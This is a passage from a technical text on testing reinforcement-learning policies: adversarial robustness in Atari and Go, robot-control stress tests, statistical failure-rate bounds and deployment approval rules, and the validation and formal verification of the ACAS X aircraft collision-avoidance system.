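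In experiments on four Atari games, DQN was vulnerable, while TRPO and A3C, which learn a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value, seemed more resistant. In one attack on DQN in the game Pong, the change was so small that it would disappear when the image was stored in the usual 8-bit format. An attacker would need access to the network's input after the camera to make that change, although larger changes could still be present in an image captured by the camera.

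*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) tests SA-DQN, a defence that adds a training penalty to keep the policy stable under small changes to the observation. The networks trained for 6 million frames on each of four Atari games, then played 50 episodes under an attack that refined its changes in 10 steps. SA-DQN earned much higher rewards than ordinary DQN in most games. A simpler defence, attacking half of the frames during training, mostly failed against strong attacks. Increasing the attack to 50 steps didn't further reduce the rewards of the most robust version.

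That version can also certify some decisions, meaning it can prove that no change within a stated limit would alter the action. The proof does not establish whether the action was right.

### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go, combines search with a network that estimates its chance of winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponents could query its network but had no access to its parameters. One of them, trained with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. Human amateurs beat this opponent, but it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

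The opponent lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Every stone is visible in Go, so the error was in the value estimate rather than the observation. KataGo learns from games against itself and doesn't use Q-learning, so these win rates don't apply to DQN. But any learned value can be confidently wrong in situations that were rare in training.

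Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new opponents | 512 | 81% |
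| Nine rounds of training against new opponents | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After the extra training, KataGo no longer lost to the original opponent, so retesting against that opponent would have suggested that the problem was solved. The defences did make attacks harder. Training the opponent with the 81% win rate took less than 5% of the effort used to train the defended program, but that opponent won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions.

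### Changed physics and delays in robot control

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones under 220 different disturbances in simulated tasks. Each method was trained with five seeds and run for 20 episodes per condition. Both groups got worse as the disturbances grew, and the robust methods' lead on a normalised scale fell from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest. Methods didn't reliably do best under the kind of change they were designed for.

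In two tasks that combined several changes, altered physics lowered scores the most. Delay alone reduced a hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because the robot falls when it corrects its movement too late. With all the changes combined, the strongest methods scored less than half as much as they normally did.

A policy could also score highly and still behave unsafely. In a drawer-opening task, two policies each achieved 99.6% performance, but one stayed within the limits on joint movement in 84% of episodes and the other in none. For a policy that controls a robot from camera images, blurring the images cut performance to 33% of normal. Changes in brightness altered the same images seven times as much but barely reduced performance, so the size of a disturbance is a poor predictor of its harm.

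Most of these are actor-critic methods, and none is a plain DQN. With only 100 episodes per method and condition, the tests also provide little evidence about rare harm.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) also uses a method that trains a policy directly. It reports the best combined results on six locomotion tasks under changed mass, noisy actions and small observation noise, but the ranking of methods may not hold under larger observation noise.

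### A test plan

The hazard analysis should determine what to vary. For the car at the junction, a plan might start like this:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Road friction | Dry road to ice |
| Camera delay | Zero to twice the longest delay measured on the car |
| Error in the other car's position | Zero to twice the largest measured error |
| Deliberate changes to the image | Up to the most an attacker could plausibly make |
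| Speed of the other car | Up to 20% above the fastest in the training data |

The tester first changes one quantity at a time, in several steps, and continues past the expected range until the policy fails, which shows how much margin there is. The tester then combines changes, starting with those that occur together, such as ice and poor visibility. When masses differ widely between robots, multiplying each mass by a factor is better than adding a constant. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes body mass this way. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) provides ready-made random and adversarial disturbances for more than sixty tasks.

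Measurements from the real system should show where normal operation lies within each range. If the real car brakes less sharply than the simulated one at every friction setting, the simulator needs correcting before its results are of much use.

For each decision, the tester records the true state, the observation, the values of all actions and the action taken. For each episode, the tester also records the return, any harm or near miss, the random seed and the exact disturbance. Running the same seeds with and without a disturbance makes its effect easier to see. After any change to the policy, the tester should repeat the old tests and train a new adversary. Finding harm too rare to appear in these runs requires a targeted search.

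When the policy makes a bad decision on a disturbed observation, the tester replays the same situation with a clean, up-to-date one. If the policy now chooses correctly, the disturbed observation caused the error. The tester then checks whether the disturbed image still contained the necessary information. If a person can still see the approaching car in it, the network misinterpreted the image. If not, the self-driving car needs a better sensor or a policy that waits when the image is unclear.

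If the policy makes the same choice with the clean observation, the tester runs rollouts from that state under the changed conditions, starting with each action in turn. If another action does better than the policy's choice, the ranking of the actions is wrong. The values may be right on a dry road but wrong on ice that looks the same to the camera. The designer then has to add the missing condition to the state or plan for the worst case, as with low sun at the junction.

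## Estimating how often a policy fails

The tests described so far show which conditions make a policy fail, but someone who has to approve the policy also needs to know how often it will fail in use. The average return doesn't show this. Crossing a clear road at the junction is worth 9 on average, with one collision in 1,000 crossings. A faster policy that earned 12 per crossing before collision penalties, but collided twice as often, would have a higher average return of 10.

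Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, trained controllers to land a simulated aircraft-like vehicle. Reward generally rose over 10 million steps of training. But the share of safe landings fell from 89.8% after 2 million steps to 78.9% after 4 million, and from 94.1% after 7 million to 87.2% after 8 million. (The test used at most 100 landings per controller, so some of this variation is chance.)

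### Defining the test before running it

The tester first needs a rule for deciding whether a run failed. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, where two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A program can check this rule on any recorded flight. Jiang and Yang count a landing as safe only if it meets six limits at touchdown, on position, pitch, horizontal speed, vertical speed and the contact of each landing leg. The rule has to be set before the first run. Otherwise, a tester who sees a car stop 40 cm from a cyclist could set the near-miss limit at 30 cm to avoid counting that run as a failure.

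How low a failure rate seems also depends on its unit. A rate of 1 in 100,000 crossings sounds low, but a fleet of 100 cars that each cross ten junctions a day would have one failure every 100 days on average.

The tester must also state the operating domain and how often each condition occurs within it. Suppose a policy fails once per million dry runs and once per thousand icy runs. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 91,000 if 1% of runs are icy, and 1 in 20,000 if 5% are.

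Records of real driving can supply these proportions. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose 118 test cases from 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes in a large US study of everyday driving. Their method spreads the cases over rare as well as common situations, then weights them so that together they resemble the full set. The final score compares the system's crash risk with that of human drivers. However, the data leave out single-vehicle crashes, so the score doesn't cover cases such as a car running off an empty road. The test cases also total only about half an hour of driving, so the result depends heavily on the weights.

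Simulated traffic also needs checking against records. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, simulated drivers at a roundabout crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 times for real drivers. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people would react to a self-driving car as they do to each other.

### The limit after a clean test

Suppose a frozen policy completes *n* independent runs without a failure, under conditions drawn from the stated distribution. If its failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

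$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 crossings without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is 0.3%, three times the true rate on the junction's clear road. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a collision.

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), put the crash rate of average US drivers at 1.9 per million miles. A self-driving car would need to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that its rate is no higher. A car exactly as safe as those drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Feng and colleagues cite much larger totals for validating a car to human level, from hundreds of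 millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Validation takes more miles when it measures deaths, which are rarer than crashes, or when it requires a precise estimate of the rate instead of an upper limit.

The result contains two probabilities. One is the failure rate, and the other is the confidence that the sample of runs was not misleading. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) explains the distinction for a related kind of bound.

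### The Bayesian version

The classical limit describes the test: a policy whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. A Bayesian limit describes the policy, but it needs a prior, a distribution that says how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution:

$$p\sim\text{Beta}(a,b)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\mid\text{data}\sim\text{Beta}(a+F,\;b+S)$$

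*F* is the number of failures and *S* the number of successes. With *a* = *b* = 1, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the rate is below a limit *p*₀ is

$$1-(1-p_0)^{n+1}$$

For a limit of 1 in 100,000, this reaches 95% after 299,571 runs, one fewer than the classical test needs.

Other priors make a bigger difference. With *a* = *b* = ½, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1, about 192,000 clean runs are enough. If the designer counts 200,000 clean runs of the previous version as prior evidence, the new version needs only 100,000. But a new version may fail where the old one succeeded, so the designer would have to justify that prior.

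### After a failure

A single failure doesn't rule out approval, but it raises the limit.

| Failures in *n* runs | 95% upper limit | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 775,000 |

With the uniform prior, the Bayesian test again needs one run fewer in each row.

The classical limits assume that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose the tester plans 300,000 runs but extends the test to 474,000 if there is one failure. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance at the second, for a total of 7.6%. To keep the total at 5%, the tester must plan the stages beforehand and divide the 5% between them.

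Usually the designer investigates the failure and retrains the policy. The earlier results then don't apply to the retrained policy, and repeating the same runs doesn't count as a new test. For example, a policy might have 100 separate faults, each of which causes a failure in one run in a million. A test of 300,000 runs would trigger about 26 of them. If retraining repairs exactly those 26, repeating the test under the same conditions produces no failures, and the formula gives an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate. But the other 74 faults still cause 7.4 failures per 100,000 runs, so a test with 300,000 freshly drawn conditions would produce about 22 failures.

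Even when each version is tested under fresh conditions, a designer who keeps retraining until one passes may accept a policy that passed by chance. If ten versions each fail on average once in 100,000 runs, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Reducing each version's chance of passing to 0.5% keeps the total below 5%, but requires 530,000 runs without a failure for each version.

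A designer who wants to widen the operating domain in steps, say from 30 to 40 to 50 km/h, can do so with less testing by using fixed-sequence testing. The tester sets the order in advance, allows each test the full 5% chance of passing an unacceptable speed by mistake, and stops at the first test that doesn't pass. The chance of approving any unacceptable speed is still at most 5%, because the tester would first have to pass the lowest unacceptable one by mistake. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses this procedure to select safe training data, but it certifies the data and not the policy that learns from them.

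### Approving a landing controller

Jiang and Yang turned the Bayesian calculation into an approval rule. They required a controller to land safely at least 95% of the time. They froze each controller, generated new landings and updated the probability that the controller met the requirement. From the 30th landing onwards, they approved the controller if this probability reached 0.95 and rejected it if the probability fell to 0.05. Otherwise they continued testing, up to 100 landings. The controllers came from two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC).

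| Controller and training steps | Safe landings | Probability of meeting the requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2 million | 89.8% | 0.01 | Reject |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.24 | Continue |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.57 | Continue |
| SAC, 1 million | 88.0% | 0.002 | Reject |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 0.96 | Approve |

The PPO controller that landed safely 95.7% of the time would have passed a rule based only on the observed share of safe landings. If 95.7% is its true success rate, showing with 95% probability that the rate exceeds 95% would take roughly 2,300 landings.

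Jiang and Yang report approving the SAC controller after 74 landings, which doesn't fit their rule. The rule approves a controller after 58 landings with no failures or after 92 with one. Checking after every landing makes wrong approvals more likely. A controller that fails in exactly 5% of landings has a 7.8% chance of approval within 100 landings. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that they did not measure how often their rule approves a bad controller.

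The requirement is also lenient for a flying vehicle, since it allows 1 unsafe landing in 20. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, the same rule would require about 300,000 consecutive safe landings instead of 58.

### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling reweights recorded episodes in off-policy evaluation. A tester can use the same idea to run dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for it:

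$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n I_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

*I*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise. *P*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of the run's conditions in real use, and *q*(*x*ᵢ) is their probability in the test.

Suppose a policy fails only on ice, in 1% of icy runs, and one run in 1,000 is icy. Its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so ordinary testing would take 5 million runs to produce 50 failures. If the tester makes half the runs icy, 10,000 runs are enough. To correct for the extra icy runs, the tester gives each one a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. This relies on the assumed frequency of ice being right. If one run in 200 is actually icy, the true failure rate is five times the estimate.

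The test must also include every condition in which the policy can fail. If the tester never samples fog, the estimate omits failures in fog. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models, guards against this by drawing some test runs from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from it, no run's weight can exceed 10. To find dangerous conditions, the paper uses the cross-entropy method, which samples some conditions, shifts the test distribution towards those that caused failures and repeats. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a similar mixture for a Go2 robot that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 runs. Without importance sampling, observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

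If the tester changes the conditions at every step, a few runs can dominate the estimate, as in off-policy evaluation. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* warns that this can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex traffic.

### Driving tests with adversarial traffic

Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by changing the traffic only at critical moments. Most of the time, the simulated vehicles around the car under test drive as people do in recorded data. At a critical moment, one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability learned by a neural network. The weight changes only at those moments, and the network was trained only on them. In a related experiment that trained a network to provoke crashes, this meant discarding 99.3% of the steps, and a network trained on all the steps failed to learn.

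On a simulated two-lane highway, a crash occurred in 1.6 of every 10 million 400-metre runs with ordinary traffic and in 3.2 of every 1,000 with adversarial traffic. The target was a 90% confidence interval extending no more than 30% either side of the estimate. Ordinary testing needs about 30 crashes to reach it, which takes 190 million runs. The adversarial test needed 91,000 runs on average, with about 290 crashes. It needed more crashes because they have unequal weights, so each gives less information.

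The team then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. Reaching the same precision took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million ordinary runs on each.

These savings depend on how the team trained the adversarial traffic. A version that collected its training data using the policy it was still learning underestimated the crash rate. The tests mainly varied other vehicles and road layout and did not vary weather, so the estimates don't include crashes caused by ice or fog.

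### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for a failure instead of counting failures. Ritchie Lee and colleagues used it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, according to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). An adversary trained by reinforcement learning chooses disturbances, and its reward is higher when they cause a failure and when they are more probable. Suppose one violent gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000 causes a collision, and so do three mild gusts in a row with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The adversary should choose the mild gusts, because that sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

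An adversary that searches for the most likely failure gives the designer a realistic scenario to study, but not a failure rate. If that failure has a probability of one in a million, it might be the only one, or it might be one of a thousand similar failures that together occur once in 1,000 runs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches tend to converge on a single failure. A search that finds nothing doesn't justify the 3/*n* limit, because the adversary chose the conditions and may have searched badly.

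Corso and colleagues treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability as separate tasks. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that solving the third can also solve the first two, because a tester who has estimated how failures are distributed already has examples of them and can pick out the most likely one.

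### Deploy, reject or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines a search for failures with an approval rule for industrial controllers, and tests the combination on simulations of a paper mill and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant.

The operator begins with a "deployment contract", which specifies the distribution of conditions (70% normal and 30% stressed), the highest acceptable failure probability (5%) and a conventional controller as a fallback. A run fails if it scores below 0.8 on a measure that combines rule violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time.

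For each policy, the search uses about 152 simulated runs, concentrated on conditions that are likely under the contract and close to the boundary between success and failure. A neural network uses the findings to predict a risk, *p̂*, and the program adds a safety margin, *m*. The rule deploys the policy if *p̂* + *m* is at most 0.05 and rejects it if *p̂* alone is above 0.05. Otherwise, it abstains and the fallback controller takes over.

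The margin comes from conformal calibration, which uses the network's past errors to bound its future ones. The team ran 500 other policies under fresh contract conditions and classed those that failed in more than 5% of runs as unsafe. The error is 0 for a safe policy and 1 − *p̂* for an unsafe one, and the margin is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors. If a new policy is comparable to the 500, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 501, so the chance that it exceeds the margin is at most 10%. An unsafe policy can be approved only if its error exceeds the margin.

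Across the two simulations, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best other method in the main comparison. DEPLOY-RL reached a decision to deploy or reject for 88.6% of policies. When the team adjusted the methods so that each decided 85% of cases, 4.8% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 7.2% for the best other method, which was not included in the main comparison.

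The 10% guarantee is about a different quantity from the 4.4%:

$$P(\text{approved and unsafe})\le 0.10$$

Of 1,000 comparable policies, on average at most 100 will be both approved and unsafe. If the rule approves 800, up to one in eight of the approved policies may be unsafe. If it approves 200, up to half may be, and if it approves only 100, all of them may be. Haroon and Fleming acknowledge that their bound has this limitation, and Jang and colleagues list guarantees that depend on the decision as an open problem.

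The guarantee can be very easy to meet. If 40 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, the other 460 have an error of 0, so the margin is 0. Even approving every policy would satisfy the bound, because only about 8% are unsafe. If 100 are unsafe and the network correctly predicts a failure rate of 20% for each, their errors are 0.8, so the margin is also 0.8 and the rule can't approve anything. To be useful in that case, the network has to give most unsafe policies a value close to 1, so *p̂* would act more as a classification of policies as safe or unsafe than as an estimate of how often they fail.

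The new policy must also be comparable to the calibration policies, which came from 18 training configurations with about 28 random seeds each. It is not comparable if the designer trained it in another way or chose it as the best of 50 attempts.

The contract allows even a correctly approved policy to fail in 5% of runs. Such a policy could succeed in all normal conditions and fail in one of every six stressed runs. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, directly testing 500 calibration policies would take about 150 million runs, even if no run failed.

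For a decision about one policy, a direct test is simpler. If the policy completes 59 runs drawn from the contract without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. This test uses fewer runs than the DEPLOY-RL search, and its conclusion is about that particular policy. However, it would reject many acceptable policies, since a policy with a 2% failure rate has only a 30% chance of passing.

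Both methods assume that the contract describes real use. When Jang and colleagues shifted the conditions by 10%, the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. A 30% shift raised it to 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%.

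## Proving properties of a policy for aircraft collision avoidance

Random testing takes about 300,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the failure rate of a fixed policy without running it. Engineers used a model of such probabilities to build ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and other researchers have since tried to prove that its advice is safe.

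### The exact failure probability of a fixed policy

A fixed policy leaves no choices open. Each state leads to the next with known probabilities, so the decision problem becomes a Markov chain. Suppose state 1 ends safely with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state 2. State 2 ends in a crash with probability 0.05 and otherwise leads back to state 1. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the probabilities of ever crashing from each state, then

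$$x_1=0.1\,x_2,\qquad x_2=0.05+0.95\,x_1$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x*₁ = 0.005 + 0.095*x*₁, so *x*₁ = 0.005/0.905, or about 0.0055. The probability from state 2 is ten times as high, about 0.055.

With more states, the equations take the form

$$x=b+Px$$

where *b* lists the probability of crashing at the next step from each state and *P* contains the transition probabilities between states that don't end the run. The equations have exactly one solution if every run is certain to end. (If some runs can go round in circles for ever, the crash probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution.) Rewards and discounting play no part.

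A test with 1,000 rollouts from state 1 would measure the same probability to within about half a percentage point, an error nearly as large as the probability. The calculation has no sampling error, and a crash probability of one in a billion takes no longer to compute.

But the result is proved only for the model. If the true probability that state 1 ends safely is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the crash probability is 0.0123, more than twice the calculated figure. The crash probability also rises, to 0.0066, if one visit in 1,000 to state 1 ends in a crash from a cause that the model leaves out and safe endings are rarer by the same amount.

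A designer who knows only ranges for the transition probabilities can still calculate limits on the crash probability. If the chance of going directly from state 1 to a safe ending is between 0.88 and 0.92, and the chance of going directly from state 2 to a crash is between 0.04 and 0.06, the overall crash probability from state 1 is between 0.35% and 0.81%. These limits are also proved, as long as the true probabilities lie within those ranges.

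### How ACAS X computes its value table

Large airliners carry TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It first gives the pilots a traffic advisory, which points out another aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. Engineers wrote TCAS II's rules by hand. ACAS X replaces them with optimised resolution logic, according to *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation by Maggard (2023) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). ACAS Xa is the version for large aircraft and ACAS Xu the one for unmanned aircraft.

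Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the approach. In its basic form, the state has five parts: the vertical distance between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are close horizontally, and the current advisory. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. A probabilistic model describes how the pilot responds and how the other aircraft, the intruder, may change its vertical speed. A near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a very large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller penalty.

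Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. Suppose an intruder is climbing towards our aircraft's altitude 20 seconds before closest approach, and has a 95% chance of levelling off safely below it. The penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an advisory. (All these numbers are invented.) If the intruder is still climbing ten seconds later, issuing an advisory then leaves a 1% chance of collision, while doing nothing leaves a 30% chance. The expected penalty is 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11 points with the advisory and 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 points without it, so the system would issue the advisory, and the value of that state is 11.

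Ten seconds earlier, waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.05 × 11 = 0.55. An immediate advisory would cut the risk to 0.1% if the intruder didn't level off, so its expected cost is 1 + 0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.05. This is higher than the expected cost of waiting, so the system waits. If only 80% of such intruders levelled off, the expected cost would be 2.2 for waiting and 1.2 for an immediate advisory, so the system would warn the pilots at once.

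In this example, waiting leaves a collision risk of 5 in 10,000, ten times the risk after an immediate advisory. As at the junction, the penalties determine whether that risk is acceptable, and it would no longer be acceptable if the penalty for a collision were more than about 2,100 points.

The sensors can't measure the state exactly, so in flight ACAS X assigns probabilities to a set of possible states. It looks up the cost of every advisory in each state, averages the costs weighted by probability and picks the advisory with the lowest average. Suppose the intruder is slightly above with probability 0.7 and slightly below with probability 0.3. Moving away from it costs 2, moving towards it costs 40 and waiting a second costs 10 in either case. Descending then costs 13.4 on average and climbing 28.6, so the system waits. If the probability that the intruder is above rises to 0.9, descending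 costs 5.8 and the system advises it. This method assumes that the uncertainty will be gone one second later, so it ignores the benefit of actions that would reduce the uncertainty.

### What a computed table changes for validation

ACAS X computes its table from a model instead of learning it by trial and error, as Q-learning does, so it avoids several of the problems with learned values. Each calculation gives a disaster with a probability of 0.001 exactly that weight, whereas the disaster might never occur in a learner's training data. Dynamic programming also updates every entry on the grid, so no state lacks data. And because the updates contain no sampling noise, taking the best value doesn't produce the overestimation that affects Q-learning.

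The remaining errors come from approximations and from differences between the model and the real world. The table stores values at grid points and interpolates between them, and the averaging over possible states is not exact. Running the policy in the model that produced the table would reveal these approximation errors but not errors in the model itself, so testers need separate encounters based on real traffic.

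### Simulated encounters over Europe

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes the largest such test in Europe. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air navigation, compared a revised version of ACAS Xa with version 7.1 of TCAS II in close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

The encounters came from a statistical model based on more than 12 million flight hours of radar data, nearly all from 2015 and 2016. If the records showed that a pilot had received a resolution advisory, the team removed its effect so that the model would generate flight paths without the influence of warnings. Each encounter lasted about 70 seconds. The safety tests took three months of cloud computing and covered about 140 million combinations of encounters and system behaviour.

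| Measure | Result for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|
| Safety benefit when pilots follow advisories | 16% to 24% greater than with TCAS II |
| Safety benefit when one pilot ignores them | About 47% greater |
| Number of resolution advisories | About 60% lower |
| Very close encounters that trigger a resolution advisory | 85%, against 97% for TCAS II |
| Encounters with an unequipped aircraft that lacked a traffic advisory at least 5 seconds before the resolution advisory | 104, against 71 for TCAS II |

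The safety measure is based on the risk ratio, which is the rate of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the rate without it. It counts both the near mid-air collisions that the system fails to prevent and those it causes. In an example from EUROCONTROL, one aircraft follows another's climb or descent, and ACAS Xa causes a near mid-air collision.

ACAS Xa was more effective than TCAS II overall, but TCAS II was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system and both pilots followed it. The difference there was about a tenth of ACAS Xa's overall gain.

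The 85% figure is harder to assess. SESAR, the European air-traffic research programme, had earlier set criteria for ACAS Xa. One mandatory criterion was that the system issue an advisory in nearly all very close encounters, with 95% as a guide, because pilots would want one. EUROCONTROL treated the criteria only as guidance, since SESAR had written them for the development phase. It found that the missing advisories were all in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly, and that safety did not suffer in simulation. This is plausible, because a system that weighs a penalty for each alert should not issue one while there is time to wait. EUROCONTROL still recommended that pilots be warned about the missing advisories in training material.

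### What the simulations leave out

The 30 billion simulated hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model used to generate them is based on only 12 million real hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a type of encounter that never occurred in those 12 million hours could still occur as often as once every 4 million hours. At that rate it would occur 7,500 times in 30 billion hours, but the simulations would not include it at all unless the model happened to generate it. The simulations also did not include wind or future traffic patterns.

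Pilots are another source of error. The European tests modelled pilots who give a standard response and pilots who don't respond at all. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019), which covers an earlier validation, also describes a "typical" model that includes the wider range of responses seen in practice. Pilots who respond late or too weakly may cause different problems from those who never respond.

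The European records contained too few encounters with several aircraft to build a reliable model. Simultaneous advisories against two intruders make up less than 1% of all resolution advisories. For encounters with several aircraft, EUROCONTROL relied on simulations, including deliberately difficult ones, from the development of the international standard and ran none of its own.

Other stress tests focused on aircraft that climb or descend together while one pilot ignores the advisory. The system then has to detect the lack of response and reverse its advice in time. An earlier version of TCAS II often failed to do this, a weakness that became prominent after two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The FAA tested ACAS X with a model made up entirely of such encounters. EUROCONTROL had built a newer version of that model but lacked the time to run it. Ritchie Lee and colleagues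 also used adaptive stress testing to check an early prototype of ACAS X.

The part of the system that tracks other aircraft has been tested much less than the part that chooses advisories. Its validation used tens of thousands of flight hours, often from flight trials. Even 90,000 hours without a tracking fault would leave a 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate of one in 30,000 hours. EUROCONTROL notes that two recent faults in TCAS II equipment appeared despite careful validation and took more than a year to find and correct. The first implementations of ACAS Xa also revealed problems, and EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019) revised the standard's requirements and tests in response.

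A correct table also can't help if the system receives no input. Maggard describes a 2006 collision over Brazil between a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet. The Embraer's pilots had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were off, so neither aircraft received an advisory.

### Proving that an advisory is safe

In work published from 2015 onwards, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved which advisories are safe for whole ranges of positions and speeds, whereas simulation checks one encounter at a time. They modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden changes such as a new advisory. A theorem-proving program checked the proof.

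A simple case shows the kind of condition they derived. Two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and ours is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, a quarter of gravity, our aircraft then takes about 3.1 seconds to reach its climb rate and gains 39 feet in that time. The other 61 feet needed for a separation of 100 feet take 2.4 seconds. The whole manoeuvre takes just over 10.5 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft will come within 500 feet of each other horizontally in 11 seconds, but not if they will do so in 10.

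This conclusion holds at any closing speed and for every flight path that fits the assumptions, with no need to sample encounters. But it assumes that the intruder keeps its course and vertical speed and that the pilot responds as specified. Jeannin and colleagues extended the proof to cases where a later advisory strengthens or reverses the first.

They then compared these conditions with the advisories from a development version of ACAS X and found states in which the advisory conflicted with the safety theorem. Such a counterexample identifies a specific state in which the advice could fail, so engineers can examine why, but it doesn't show how often aircraft will be in that state. A designer who minimises average cost may knowingly accept an unsafe advisory in a very improbable state, but the proof at least makes that decision explicit.

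### From a large table to small neural networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft to turn left or right. Its table needs more variables than the vertical version's because it covers the intruder's distance, bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are close vertically and the previous advisory. An early version of the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an onboard computer.

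In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed replacing the table with neural networks. The version that later researchers studied has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units and returns a cost for each of five advisories. Each network has 13,305 adjustable parameters, and all 45 together have about 600,000, which fit into less than 3 megabytes.

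The networks learned to reproduce the table, so they depend on its model and add errors of their own. A small error can change the advice wherever two advisories have nearly equal costs. Because the inputs vary continuously, checking the networks at the table's grid points would leave infinitely many points in between unchecked.

### What a solver can prove about one decision

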